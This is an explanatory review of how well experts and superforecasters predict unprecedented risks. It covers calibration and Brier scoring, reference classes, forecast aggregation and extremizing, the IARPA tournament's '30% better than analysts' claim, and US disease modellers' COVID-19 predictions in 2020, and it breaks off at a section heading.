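# Expert and forecaster predictions of risks with no base rate: accuracy, calibration and their limits

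## What calibration measures, and what it means for a risk to have no base rate

Most probability estimates for dangers such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI) come from domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts work on the subject professionally, for example as virologists, arms-control analysts or machine-learning researchers. Superforecasters are generalists who finished at the top of earlier forecasting tournaments, in which organisers scored volunteers' predictions about world events.

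Experts and forecasters can disagree widely about an event that has never happened. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament that asked both groups for the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The median answer was about 3% among specialists and about 0.4% among forecasters with proven records. Rain forecasts can be checked against how often it rains, but nobody can do that for extinction, so the case for either number has to rest on the forecasters' record on other questions or on the specialists' understanding of the danger. Judging such a case requires a few terms, many of them from meteorology.

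### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events she gives a 20% chance happen, and about 70% of those she gives a 70% chance. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. A single forecast of 3% cannot be well or badly calibrated, because the event either happens or does not.

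Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A person can have either discrimination or calibration without the other. In an invented example, a person forecasts the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, three of which turn out "yes".

- Anna gives every question 30%.
- Ben gives 2% to the three events that happen and 1% to the seven that do not.
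- Clara gives 60% to five questions, among them the three that turn out "yes", and 0% to the other five.

Anna is perfectly calibrated, since three in ten of her 30% forecasts came true, but her forecasts don't distinguish one question from another. Ben ranked the questions flawlessly, but his probabilities were so low that anyone who took them at face value would have prepared for nothing. Clara is calibrated and also discriminates between questions, though less sharply than Ben. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference between calibration and discrimination with Ben's 2% and 1%, and with a forecaster who announces a 25% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on a quarter of days.

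Ben's fault is easier to correct than Anna's. Someone who has seen enough of his forecasts can learn to read "2%" as "yes", but relabelling Anna's forecasts would not make them more informative. A specialist could in principle resemble Ben, correctly judging which dangers are serious but giving them the wrong probabilities. Correcting those probabilities would require a record of past forecasts with known outcomes, which does not exist for unprecedented risks.

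### Scoring a forecast

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not exploit. Under many older schemes, a forecaster could do better by working out which forecast the scheme rewarded than by saying what he thought the weather would do. The score that Brier (1950) proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* is, in the form now usual for yes-or-no questions:

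Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by announcing the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q and announces p. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², where lower is better. The slope of this expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), so her expected score is lowest at p = q and gets worse if she exaggerates or hedges.

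The Brier score also splits into parts that correspond to calibration and discrimination. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. The calibration error is the squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency with which those events happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. Then

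Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + f(1 − f)

where f is the overall frequency. With three events in ten the last term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for everybody.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Ben | 0.288 | 0.210 | 0.288 |
| Clara | 0 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

Real forecasters fall between these types. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain followed only about half of those that put its chance at 80% or more. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, but the forecasts were overconfident. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) reports much better calibration for the pooled forecasts of 562 volunteers on disease outbreaks, with a calibration error of just 0.0015 after grouping the probabilities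 into bands of five percentage points.

Published Brier scores can be on different scales, so they aren't always directly comparable. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and makes the scale run from 0 to 2. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, and repeating "30%" every time would have scored 0.42, double Anna's 0.21. The US intelligence tournament that produced the superforecasters also used the doubled scale. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, calculates that a person who says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32 on this scale, about the middle of that tournament's field.

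The log score, the main alternative to the Brier score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 30% scores ln 0.3 = −1.20 if the event happens and ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it does not. Scores closer to zero are better. The log score also rewards honesty, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. Clara's five forecasts of 0% did not hurt her score because none of those events happened. If one had, her Brier score for that question would have been 1 and her log score would have been minus infinity.

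If the catastrophe does not happen, the specialist's 3% gets a Brier score of 0.0009 and the forecaster's 0.4% gets 0.000016, a gap that would be lost among the ordinary questions of any tournament. Their log scores are −0.030 and −0.004. If the catastrophe does happen, the Brier scores are 0.94 and 0.99, both close to the worst possible, and only the log scores (−3.5 and −5.5) show that the specialist was much less wrong. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to calculate the second set of scores, so the forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and the lower forecast then always scores better.

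### Base rates and the choice of a reference class

When no scores support a forecast, the natural alternative is to rely on history. A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among past cases of the same kind, and those cases are called the reference class. AI Impacts reports that trained participants in the intelligence tournament noted which principles from their training they had used for a forecast, and that the use of comparison classes was the only principle significantly associated with accuracy. The standard advice is to begin with the "outside view", the frequency in similar cases, and then adjust it for the details of the case.

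A base rate depends on which cases count as similar. For example, the chance that a 60-year-old man who smokes and swims every morning will reach 80 could be estimated from the survival rate of men his age, smokers his age or daily swimmers his age. These rates differ, though all of them may be accurate, and the data do not settle which group to use. Narrowing the group until it fits him exactly leaves him as its only member, so there is no survival rate on which to base an estimate.

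Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many regard it as fatal to the frequentist view that a probability is a frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of the rival interpretations also face it, including the subjectivist view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. His argument matters here because 3% and 0.4% are both degrees of belief. Neither person claims to have counted anything, and either can hold their number without naming a reference class. But once one of them gives a reason, such as "species rarely die out" or "new technologies seldom do what alarmed people feared", that reason relies on a reference class, and the other person can propose a different one.

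Some sceptics go further and conclude that a unique event has no probability at all. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace this position to Mill and Keynes, and present the counterargument that every event is unique in some way and that how unique it looks depends on how one defines its class. The counterargument is sound, since each election is unique and people still forecast elections with measurable success. But unique events are not all equally hard to forecast, so it helps to separate three degrees of precedent when comparing experts with forecasters.

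**A good reference class exists.** Seasonal influenza returns every winter, and health agencies have tracked it for decades. A forecaster predicting how many US states will report high levels of flu-like illness in mid-January can look up the same week in earlier years. The forecaster must still make some judgements, such as whether to include the 2009 pandemic, but sensible choices give similar answers, and the outcome is known within weeks.

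A forecaster may have to choose between several imperfect reference classes. In January 2020, the new coronavirus could be compared with two related viruses, SARS and MERS, or with the influenza strain of 2009. SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2002–03 before health authorities stopped it, and MERS had passed repeatedly from camels to people since 2012 without spreading widely. The 2009 influenza strain spread around the world within months. SARS and MERS therefore suggested containment, while the 2009 strain suggested a pandemic. Choosing between them depended on facts about transmission, such as whether people without symptoms could infect others. Specialists were better placed to judge these facts, but nobody yet knew them for certain.

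**No case has occurred.** Technology has never caused human extinction, but that does not make the probability zero. Eighty years without extinction are compatible with a yearly risk of one in a million, and also with one of 1 in 300. People would observe no past extinctions whatever the risk, because they can only observe a history that humanity has survived. Forecasters must therefore use substitutes, such as the extinction rate of mammal species or the fate of earlier alarms about technology, and each differs from human extinction in ways that may be decisive. Nuclear war is an intermediate case between the new coronavirus and extinction. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945 and several crises have followed, but two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war.

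There is still no agreement on how much the outside view helps when there are no past cases. AI Impacts notes that people often declare a situation unprecedented, dismiss historical averages and turn out wrong. It also concedes that the tournament evidence, which covers geopolitical events a few years ahead at most, is not direct evidence about advanced AI.

### Credentials and results

Organisers choose domain experts by their credentials. For the 2022 tournament, two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Superforecasters qualify through the accuracy of their past forecasts. The first superforecasters were the top 2% of volunteers in each year of the intelligence tournament, and about 70% of them kept that rank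 the following year, which luck alone would not produce. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters' accuracy held up two years in a row across hundreds of questions.

Organisers have a practical reason to treat the groups differently: ranking specialists by results requires many questions in their field with known outcomes, and many fields have few. A biosecurity researcher can publish for twenty years without stating a probability that anyone could score. Her publications show that she understands how pathogens spread, which is what the organiser wants from her, but they don't show whether the events she calls 3% likely happen 3% of the time.

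Superforecasters earn their rank through accuracy on the questions they were asked. The intelligence tournament mostly asked about events between a month and a year away, chosen so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. It therefore did little to test whether forecasters could distinguish a 0.4% risk from a 3% risk.

The groups also overlap. The wider term "skilled forecasters" covers everyone with a good forecasting record, including superforecasters. It also includes people such as the 132 participants in Sell and colleagues' disease contest whom the forecasting company Hypermind had vetted. Of the ten best participants in that contest, seven worked in public health or another health field and three were Hypermind forecasters with no health background. The winner was one of the very few people who were both health professionals and Hypermind forecasters.

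### Turning many forecasts into one

Published group estimates nearly always combine individual ones, and when the probabilities are small, the method of combining them can affect the result as much as who is in the group. Suppose five people give a catastrophe probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 1% and 30%. The median is 0.4%. The plain average, also called the linear pool, is 6.3%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives 0.8%. A reader who sees only the median will not learn that one of the five gave 30%, and that single estimate accounts for almost all of the linear pool.

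Averages have another weakness. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always sub-optimal, because it does not combine the forecasters' information. If several people each say 60% based on different evidence, the average is 60%, but someone who had seen all the evidence could be far more confident.

Giving more weight to people who have been accurate before can improve a combined forecast. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) separates standard methods, such as simple averaging and prediction markets, from customised ones that need data on past performance. The gain from customised methods can be large. On 54 questions in the disease contest, where lower scores are better, the typical participant scored 0.466, no better than the 0.465 from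 giving every answer the same probability. The simple average of all forecasts scored 0.331, and using only the newest 30% lowered this to 0.276. The full procedure also gave more weight to accurate and active participants and corrected for underconfidence. It scored 0.245, and no individual beat it. For human extinction there is no past performance to weight by, so the weights would have to come from other questions, on the assumption that people who are accurate on those are also accurate about extinction.

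The adjustment for underconfidence is known as extremizing: it pushes an average towards 0 or 1. The formula that Baron and colleagues use is

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which amounts to multiplying the log odds by a. With a = 2.5, an average of 70% becomes 89%. They give two reasons why an average needs the push. Near the ends of the scale, errors are lopsided: if the best available estimate is 90%, a forecaster can err upwards by at most 10 points but downwards by as much as 90, so random error drags the average towards the middle. Besides this, each forecaster knows that she lacks some of the evidence and sensibly shades her answer towards 50%, and averaging does not undo the shading. The median escapes the lopsided errors but not the shading.

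In the first year of the intelligence tournament, the best value of a for averaged forecasts was 2.43 among people who rated themselves more expert on a question and 3.08 among the rest. Baron and colleagues expected this, since people who think they have most of the evidence move their answers less toward 50%. In later data they found cases where the best value was below 1, probably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the amount of extremizing is a free parameter. Fitting it requires questions with known outcomes, and a value that suits questions about elections and border clashes may not suit questions on other subjects.

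For small probabilities, it is also unclear which direction extremizing should move a forecast. With a = 2.5, the formula lowers the specialist's 3% to about 1 in 6,000 and the forecaster's 0.4% to about one in a million. Both results assume that a person who knew nothing would say 50%, which is an odd starting point for a forecast of human extinction. The paper *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes extremizing more exactly as a move away from a prior probability, the one a person would hold before seeing any particular evidence. If that prior is 1%, multiplying each forecast's distance from it in log odds by 2.5 lowers 0.4% only to 0.1% and raises 3% to 14%. For influenza, past winters supply the prior. For an event that has never happened, somebody has to choose it, and the specialist and the forecaster may well disagree because they chose different priors.

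## The intelligence tournament and the claim that forecasters beat analysts by 30 percent

Superforecasters owe much of their reputation to the claim that they beat US intelligence analysts by 30%, although the analysts could read classified reports. The study usually cited for this claim had no group made up only of superforecasters, and much of the gap it found may come from how the organisers combined each side's forecasts.

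### The tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament from 2011 to 2015 to find better ways of combining many people's judgements into one forecast. Research groups built their own platforms and recruited their own forecasters, but all answered the same questions (*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, 2021). According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, five university-led teams took part, and after the second year IARPA continued to fund only the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the project's success to training against common biases, teamwork and prediction markets, elite teams, and better algorithms.

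The questions had definite answers and near deadlines. Brand (2015), in *Superforecasting*, a summary of a talk by Tetlock, gives examples: whether President Assad of Syria would still be in power at the end of the next year, and whether Russia and China would hold joint naval exercises in the Mediterranean within six months. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, count 482 resolved questions over four seasons of about nine months each. Half were open for 82 days or less. Forecasters could revise their answers at any time. The project averaged their Brier scores over every day a question was open, so reacting early to news improved a forecaster's score.

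The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. They took about two hours of tests and an hour of training, and active forecasters received a gift certificate worth $150 to $250 a season. Some gave probabilities alone, some worked in teams, and others traded in play-money prediction markets. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of $30 for a contract that pays $100 amounts to a 30% forecast. Each season the project invited the top 2% of every group, ranked by Brier score or market earnings, to become superforecasters.

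The superforecasters' lead came partly from skill and partly from luck. Besides their 70% retention rate, AI Impacts reports a correlation of 0.65 between one year's performance and the next across all forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues found weaker correlations among volunteers who never reached the top 2%: 0.38 for those who stated probabilities and 0.20 for market traders, whose rank can depend on a single large bet.

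In the fourth season, there were enough superforecasters to fill both a market and a set of teams. Atanasov and colleagues used 136 questions to compare them with groups of ordinary volunteers more than three times as large. The scores are on the doubled Brier scale.

| How the forecasts became one number | Ordinary volunteers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Teams, plain average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
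| Teams, weighted and extremized | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Replacing ordinary volunteers with superforecasters improved accuracy by about 21%. The difference between markets and the weighted team forecasts was not statistically significant. Most superforecasters kept to the format they already knew and worked only with each other, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate individual talent.

Superforecasters' lead in the fourth season came from discrimination, which was 0.44 for their teams' pooled forecasts and 0.37 for those of ordinary volunteers' teams. Calibration error was tiny for both, at 0.009 for superforecasters and 0.008 for ordinary volunteers.

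### Where the 30% came from

David Ignatius published the figure in the *Washington Post* on 1 November 2013. Citing a participant in the project, he wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. He did not say which forecasts this referred to.

Later writers attached the claim to an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who managed ACE, and three colleagues. The dates don't fit well, because the paper's data cover 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and fewer than a fifth had closed when the column appeared. Good Judgment is the company that continues the project's work, and two of its executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, wonder whether Ignatius had seen forecasts from the previous season.

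Goldstein and colleagues compared the project's forecasts with those of a prediction market where intelligence agency analysts traded. According to Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the analysts' market had a Brier score of 0.23, and the project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower.

That method, "All Surveys Logit", combined the latest probabilities from volunteers who stated them directly, giving more weight to those with good records, relevant expertise and high test scores. It then extremized the result, moving it closer to 0 or 1. Only a few dozen of the thousands of volunteers were superforecasters. Goldstein and colleagues chose the method after seeing how about twenty methods had performed, which biases the comparison in its favour, though they replied that several others came within 2% of it.

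In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin put the volunteer forecasters' advantage over intelligence analysts at 10% when both groups used prediction markets. The difference was not statistically significant.

| How the forecasts became one number | Analysts | Project volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.23 | About 10% better, not significant |
| Plain average of stated probabilities | No data | Notably worse than the analysts' market |
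| Best weighted and extremized pool | No data | 0.15 |

The volunteers were clearly worse than the analysts or a third better, depending on how the organisers combined their answers. Even the design of a market can matter more than the 10% gap between the volunteers and the analysts. In the same season, the project randomly assigned volunteers to markets where they traded either with each other or with an automated market maker that always quoted a price. Atanasov and colleagues report that the automated market was 14% more accurate over 147 questions.

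Leech and Yagudin suspect that the analysts would have closed much of the gap if someone had collected their probabilities directly and pooled them with the project's algorithm. Nobody has published such a test. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the algorithm may not explain the whole gap. Part of its benefit comes from selecting people, because it gives more weight to forecasters with better past accuracy. In the fourth season's ordinary teams, the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. The full algorithm lowered those teams' error score from 0.228 to 0.203 that season, but a plain average of superforecasters did better, at 0.166.

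Good Judgment relies on an indirect comparison. There was no superforecaster market until the fourth season, when the company's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference between it and All Surveys Logit. All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% a year earlier, so a superforecaster market would probably have beaten the analysts' market too, but by an unknown margin. A difference can be sizeable without being statistically significant. In Atanasov and colleagues' data for the fourth season, the superforecasters' teams scored 10% better than their market, and that gap was not significant either. The comparison also sets the top 2% of volunteers against analysts who were not selected for accuracy. A fair comparison would use a market of the top 2% of analysts.

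Some researchers have nevertheless come to treat the claim as established. Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2017 that superforecasters had outperformed analysts by roughly 30%, citing Goldstein. Atanasov and colleagues still cited him in 2024 for the claim that elite teams beat professionals who had access to classified information. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that the website of their company, Good Judgment, had added to the confusion, and they say the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

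### Whether the analysts were domain experts

Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, objected in the comments on Leech and Yagudin's review that even an outright win for the superforecasters over the analysts' market would be little evidence about domain experts. Intelligence analysts are usually specialists, but the tournament's questions covered the whole world, so an expert on the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble. Analysts chose their own questions, so some may have kept to their field, but others may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. Much of the information about the market is classified, so outsiders can't easily find out how analysts used it. Leech agreed that the study is not much evidence either way about experts.

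The market also differed from the analysts' normal product. The agencies still inform policymakers mainly through written reports, and they have struggled to build crowdsourced forecasts into their analysis, according to *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022). In 2018, Stastny and Lehner tried to compare the market with such reports. To turn the prose into numbers, they had five analysts who had not worked on the reports state their own forecasts and then estimate the probabilities that each report implied. In their comparison, the market was more accurate.

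Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate...*, disputed the result. The five readers' average Brier scores for the reports ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 and had a correlation of 0.98 with the readers' scores for their own forecasts. The exercise may therefore have measured the readers' skill more than the quality of the reports. Stastny and Lehner have replied, but the same kind of report evidently scored much better when its reader was an accurate forecaster.

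### The wider evidence on forecasters and experts

Leech and Yagudin looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts. They were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts, and many of those were poor. In several, the experts had aims other than accuracy or were too few to form a good combined forecast. In the study they rated best, on a disease-forecasting platform, skilled forecasters and health professionals were about equally accurate. They gave a 40% chance that specialist knowledge matters more in complex fields such as machine learning, where it might be better to recruit competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting.

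Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of the research in the review did not include superforecasters, so it could not show how they compare with experts. He is right, but without such research, the claim that superforecasters are better also lacks support. In their 2023 article for IFP, an American think tank, Leech and Yagudin tentatively estimated that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts who have no training in probabilistic forecasting. They add that the available research provides little evidence on how the best forecasters compare with the best experts.

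A later tournament at FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, seemed to support the original claim, because its 60 best participants did better than defence researchers with access to classified information. But luck inflated their lead, because the organisers picked those 60 by their results over the same three years they used to compare the groups. The Good Judgment Project avoided this error by choosing superforecasters on one season's results and testing them on the next.

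Secret information can also be decisive. From early December 2021, US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" and later "very high". Leech and Yagudin recount that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February. One case proves little about averages, but it shows that a general accuracy score can hide exceptions like this one.

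### What "Expert Political Judgment" tested

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) mainly compared specialists forecasting in their own field with equally credentialed specialists forecasting outside it. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. The book also has a reputation as earlier proof that amateurs match experts. Leech thinks so many readers, himself included, remembered the outsiders as amateurs because Tetlock called them "dilettantes" and defined the term only in the last appendix. The book could not have tested superforecasters, since nobody had yet identified any.

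Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, restate the book's finding that specialists forecasting one to five years ahead struggled to beat the outsiders, and also struggled to beat simple extrapolation from base rates on changes of leader, policy shifts and economic indicators. The book did not show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although reviewers often read it that way and Leech and Yagudin's IFP article comes close to that reading.

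The same paper scores some of Tetlock's leftover questions from 1988 and 1997, which asked about changes up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. The paper lists small samples, crude measures of expertise and a rushed schedule as limitations. It also rescores the forecasts under alternative histories. The specialists' advantage grows if Iran acquired the bomb before 2022 and disappears if there was a nuclear war. The finding that specialists forecast proliferation better therefore depends partly on there having been no nuclear war.

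### Conditions that catastrophic risks do not offer

The Good Judgment Project could separate skill from luck because it had so many results. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events in the first two years. That is about 200 forecasts each, and most of the outcomes were known within months. Forecasters could see their scores and change their habits. The organisers could promote the best 2%, check whether they were still ahead the following season, and use the results of earlier seasons to set the algorithm's weights and the degree of extremizing.

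A forecast of human extinction before 2100 allows none of this. If made in 2022, it takes 78 years to resolve, about 350 times as long as the tournament's median question, and it provides only one outcome to score. Forecasters can revise their number whenever news arrives, as they did for Assad, but they will have no outcome to check their revisions against in the meantime.

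## Weekly predictions by American disease modellers, February to May 2020

COVID-19 had no close precedent, but forecasters could check their predictions about it within days, unlike predictions about extinction. In mid-February 2020, before any large-scale computational model of the US outbreak was public, two biostatisticians began asking specialists for weekly predictions. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports the results of 13 surveys, the last in mid-May.

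The survey organisers defined an expert as a researcher who had spent much of their career building or interpreting models of infectious disease. They approached 72 experts, of whom 41 took part at least once and about 19 took part in an average week. The surveys contained 73 questions, 48 of which had measurable outcomes. When asked how they reached their answers, the modellers typically attributed about 75% to models and experience and the rest to intuition.

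McAndrew and Reich published the results and sent them each week to state and federal health agencies. Their online repository, *COVID19 expert survey* (McAndrew and Reich, 2020), lists news coverage of eight surveys. The news site FiveThirtyEight covered seven of them. *Rolling Stone*, *The Economist* and Vox each covered one of those seven, and *Science News* covered the eighth.

One question in the first survey was whether the United States would have more than 100 confirmed cases on 1 April, according to McAndrew's slides, *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19*. By 29 March, the country had 139,061.

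### How three numbers became a probability distribution

Until April, most of the questions about case and death counts asked for the smallest possible, most likely and largest possible value. McAndrew and Reich converted each answer into a triangular distribution. The probability is zero at the smallest value, rises in a straight line to a peak at the most likely value, and falls in a straight line to zero at the largest. With s, m and l for the three values, the height of the triangle at x is

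2(x − s) / ((l − s)(m − s)) between s and m

2(l − x) / ((l − s)(l − m)) between m and l

and zero everywhere else.

Suppose a modeller answers 10,000 cases as the lowest number, 15,000 as the most likely and 30,000 as the highest. Three quarters of her probability lies above 15,000, because that side of the triangle is longer, and her median is about 17,800. Her 80% interval runs from about 13,200 to 24,500, and she gives no probability to 40,000 cases.

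McAndrew and Reich averaged the modellers' distributions with equal weights to form a linear pool. Suppose one modeller gives almost no chance to more than 40,000 cases, and another gives it 43%, having answered 12,000, 25,000 and 80,000 for the smallest, most likely and largest counts. The pooled probability is 21%. A linear pool includes every outcome that at least one modeller thinks possible, and it is usually wider than a typical modeller's distribution.

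The conversion treats the "largest possible" number as a true maximum, although many people would answer with a high but realistic number. McAndrew and Reich later asked for percentiles instead, such as a number that the outcome had a 95% chance of staying below, because they thought this was clearer. For weekly cases, they switched on 13 April to asking for the probability that the number would fall in each of several ranges.

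### Cases one week ahead

In every survey, the modellers predicted how many cases the country would have reported by the following Sunday. In the first four surveys, the pooled median was on average 51% below the actual count. In the other nine, the average difference was 2.5%. McAndrew and Reich point out that accuracy improved after 9 March, when they started telling the modellers how their previous predictions had turned out.

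The 2.5% is an average in which high and low errors cancel. The fifth survey, on 16–17 March, was far too low. According to its summary, reproduced in a forum thread titled *expert opinions*, the modellers expected reported cases to triple within a week, and the summary's other figures imply a starting count of about 3,500. A week later the count was 33,404, according to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021), a paper mainly about British experts and the public. If the pooled median was three times the starting count, it was 68% too low, and the medians in the other eight surveys must have been about 11% too high on average.

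The task also became easier. The modellers were predicting the total number of cases so far, which changes by only a small percentage in a week once growth slows. An unreviewed user essay on Metaculus gives totals of 1,152,006 for 3 May and 1,322,807 for 10 May. A forecast of no new cases would have been 13% too low for that week, compared with 89% too low for the week after 15 March. Feedback may well have helped the modellers, but their smaller errors are weak evidence that it did.

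### What exponential growth does to an error

Recchia and colleagues note that small differences in how an infection spreads can grow into large differences in outcomes. If cases double every d days, N cases become N × 2^(t/d) after t days. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and a forecaster believes they double every four days when they actually double every three.

| Days ahead | Forecast | Actual | Actual ÷ forecast |
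|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2 |
| 24 | 64,000 | 256,000 | 4 |
| 36 | 512,000 | 4,096,000 | 8 |

If a forecaster assumes that a count doubles every four days when it actually doubles every three, the ratio of the actual count to the forecast doubles every 12 days.

The March figures show the same effect. The forecast that cases would triple in a week implied doubling every 4.4 days, or growth of 17% a day. Reported cases actually doubled about every 2.2 days, or 38% a day, so after one week the count was 3.2 times the forecast. If both rates had continued for a second week, the count would have been ten times the forecast. Growth slowed, but a forecast of a second tripling would still have been too low by a factor of 4.4 on 29 March. Some of the rise probably came from wider testing, which a model of transmission alone would not predict.

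Equal errors in the growth rate, above and below, also produce unequal errors in the number of cases. In the invented example, doubling times of three and six days give growth rates equally far above and below the four-day rate. After 12 days, they lead to 16,000 and 4,000 cases, compared with 8,000 in the central forecast. A modeller whose uncertainty about the growth rate is the same in both directions therefore needs an upper limit twice as far from her central forecast as her lower limit. After 24 days, it has to be four times as far.

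### Deaths by the end of 2020

In five surveys between 16 March and 4 May, disease modellers predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020. The first version of the question included the death tolls of recent influenza seasons, which ranged from 11,000 to 95,000. The medians of the modellers' pooled predictions ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000. The COVID Tracking Project, which compiled state data, counted 336,802 deaths by 31 December, so the medians were about 25% to 55% too low.

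The probabilities look better than the medians. In mid-March, when the country had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, the pooled forecast was a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths and about a 46% chance of more than 250,000. A forecast of 46% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But a forecaster who relied on the influenza record might have said 5%, which would have scored 0.90.

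The modellers also did better than a computational model that the federal government used. In late March that model, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. Models of this kind usually fit deaths to a curve from places that have already been through the outbreak, such as Wuhan, according to the Society of Actuaries' *Projections of COVID-19 Hospitalizations and Deaths* (2020). In effect, this makes Wuhan the reference class. The surveyed modellers, by contrast, gave an average probability of 73% in mid-March to a second wave between August and December.

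The modellers were still very uncertain. In the survey of 30 March, their pooled forecast had a 10th percentile of 83,500 deaths, a median of 262,500 and a 90th percentile of 1 million. A few very high answers pulled the mean up to 566,000. The forecast was therefore 22% too low if judged by its median, but 68% too high if judged by its mean.

Some of that width was justified, because the early data were consistent with very different fatality rates. The Society of Actuaries describes a study by Oxford researchers who reproduced the first British and Italian death counts with a fatality rate of either 1% or 0.1% of infections. The lower rate fitted if the outbreak had started somewhat earlier and infected many more people. The two rates had very different implications for the rest of the year.

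### Infections and the effects of reopening

Nobody could count infections directly, so the modellers estimated the share that had been confirmed as cases. Across seven surveys from 2 March to 27 April, their pooled medians lay between 6% and 16%. Three of four reconstructions from early 2021 gave much higher infection totals than the modellers had estimated, and some of them suggest that the confirmed share may have been as low as 0.1%. For early March, the modellers' pooled estimates of total infections were between a hundredth and a thousandth of the later figures, though the gap had mostly closed by the end of April.

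The modellers' estimates agreed with computational models published at the time, but this was poor evidence that either was right, since McAndrew and Reich suspect that the modellers had relied on those models. The later reconstructions are also uncertain, so the size of the modellers' error can only be estimated.

The surveys also asked how many daily cases three states would have if they loosened restrictions and if they did not. Only one of the two scenarios can happen, so half of these forecasts can never be scored. McAndrew and Reich found that forecasts were more accurate for the scenarios closer to what happened.

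| State | Scenario counted as having happened | Error | Error under the other scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Restrictions not loosened | 18% | 75% |
| Texas | Restrictions loosened | 23% | 54% |
| Washington | No accelerated restart in all counties | 5% | 76% |

Deciding which scenario had happened took some judgement. McAndrew and Reich classed Georgia as keeping its restrictions because it extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk, which is a loose match. If Georgia counts as having loosened them, the relevant error is 75%. Washington reopened 25 of its 39 counties, which fits neither of its scenarios exactly.

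### Whether the intervals were calibrated

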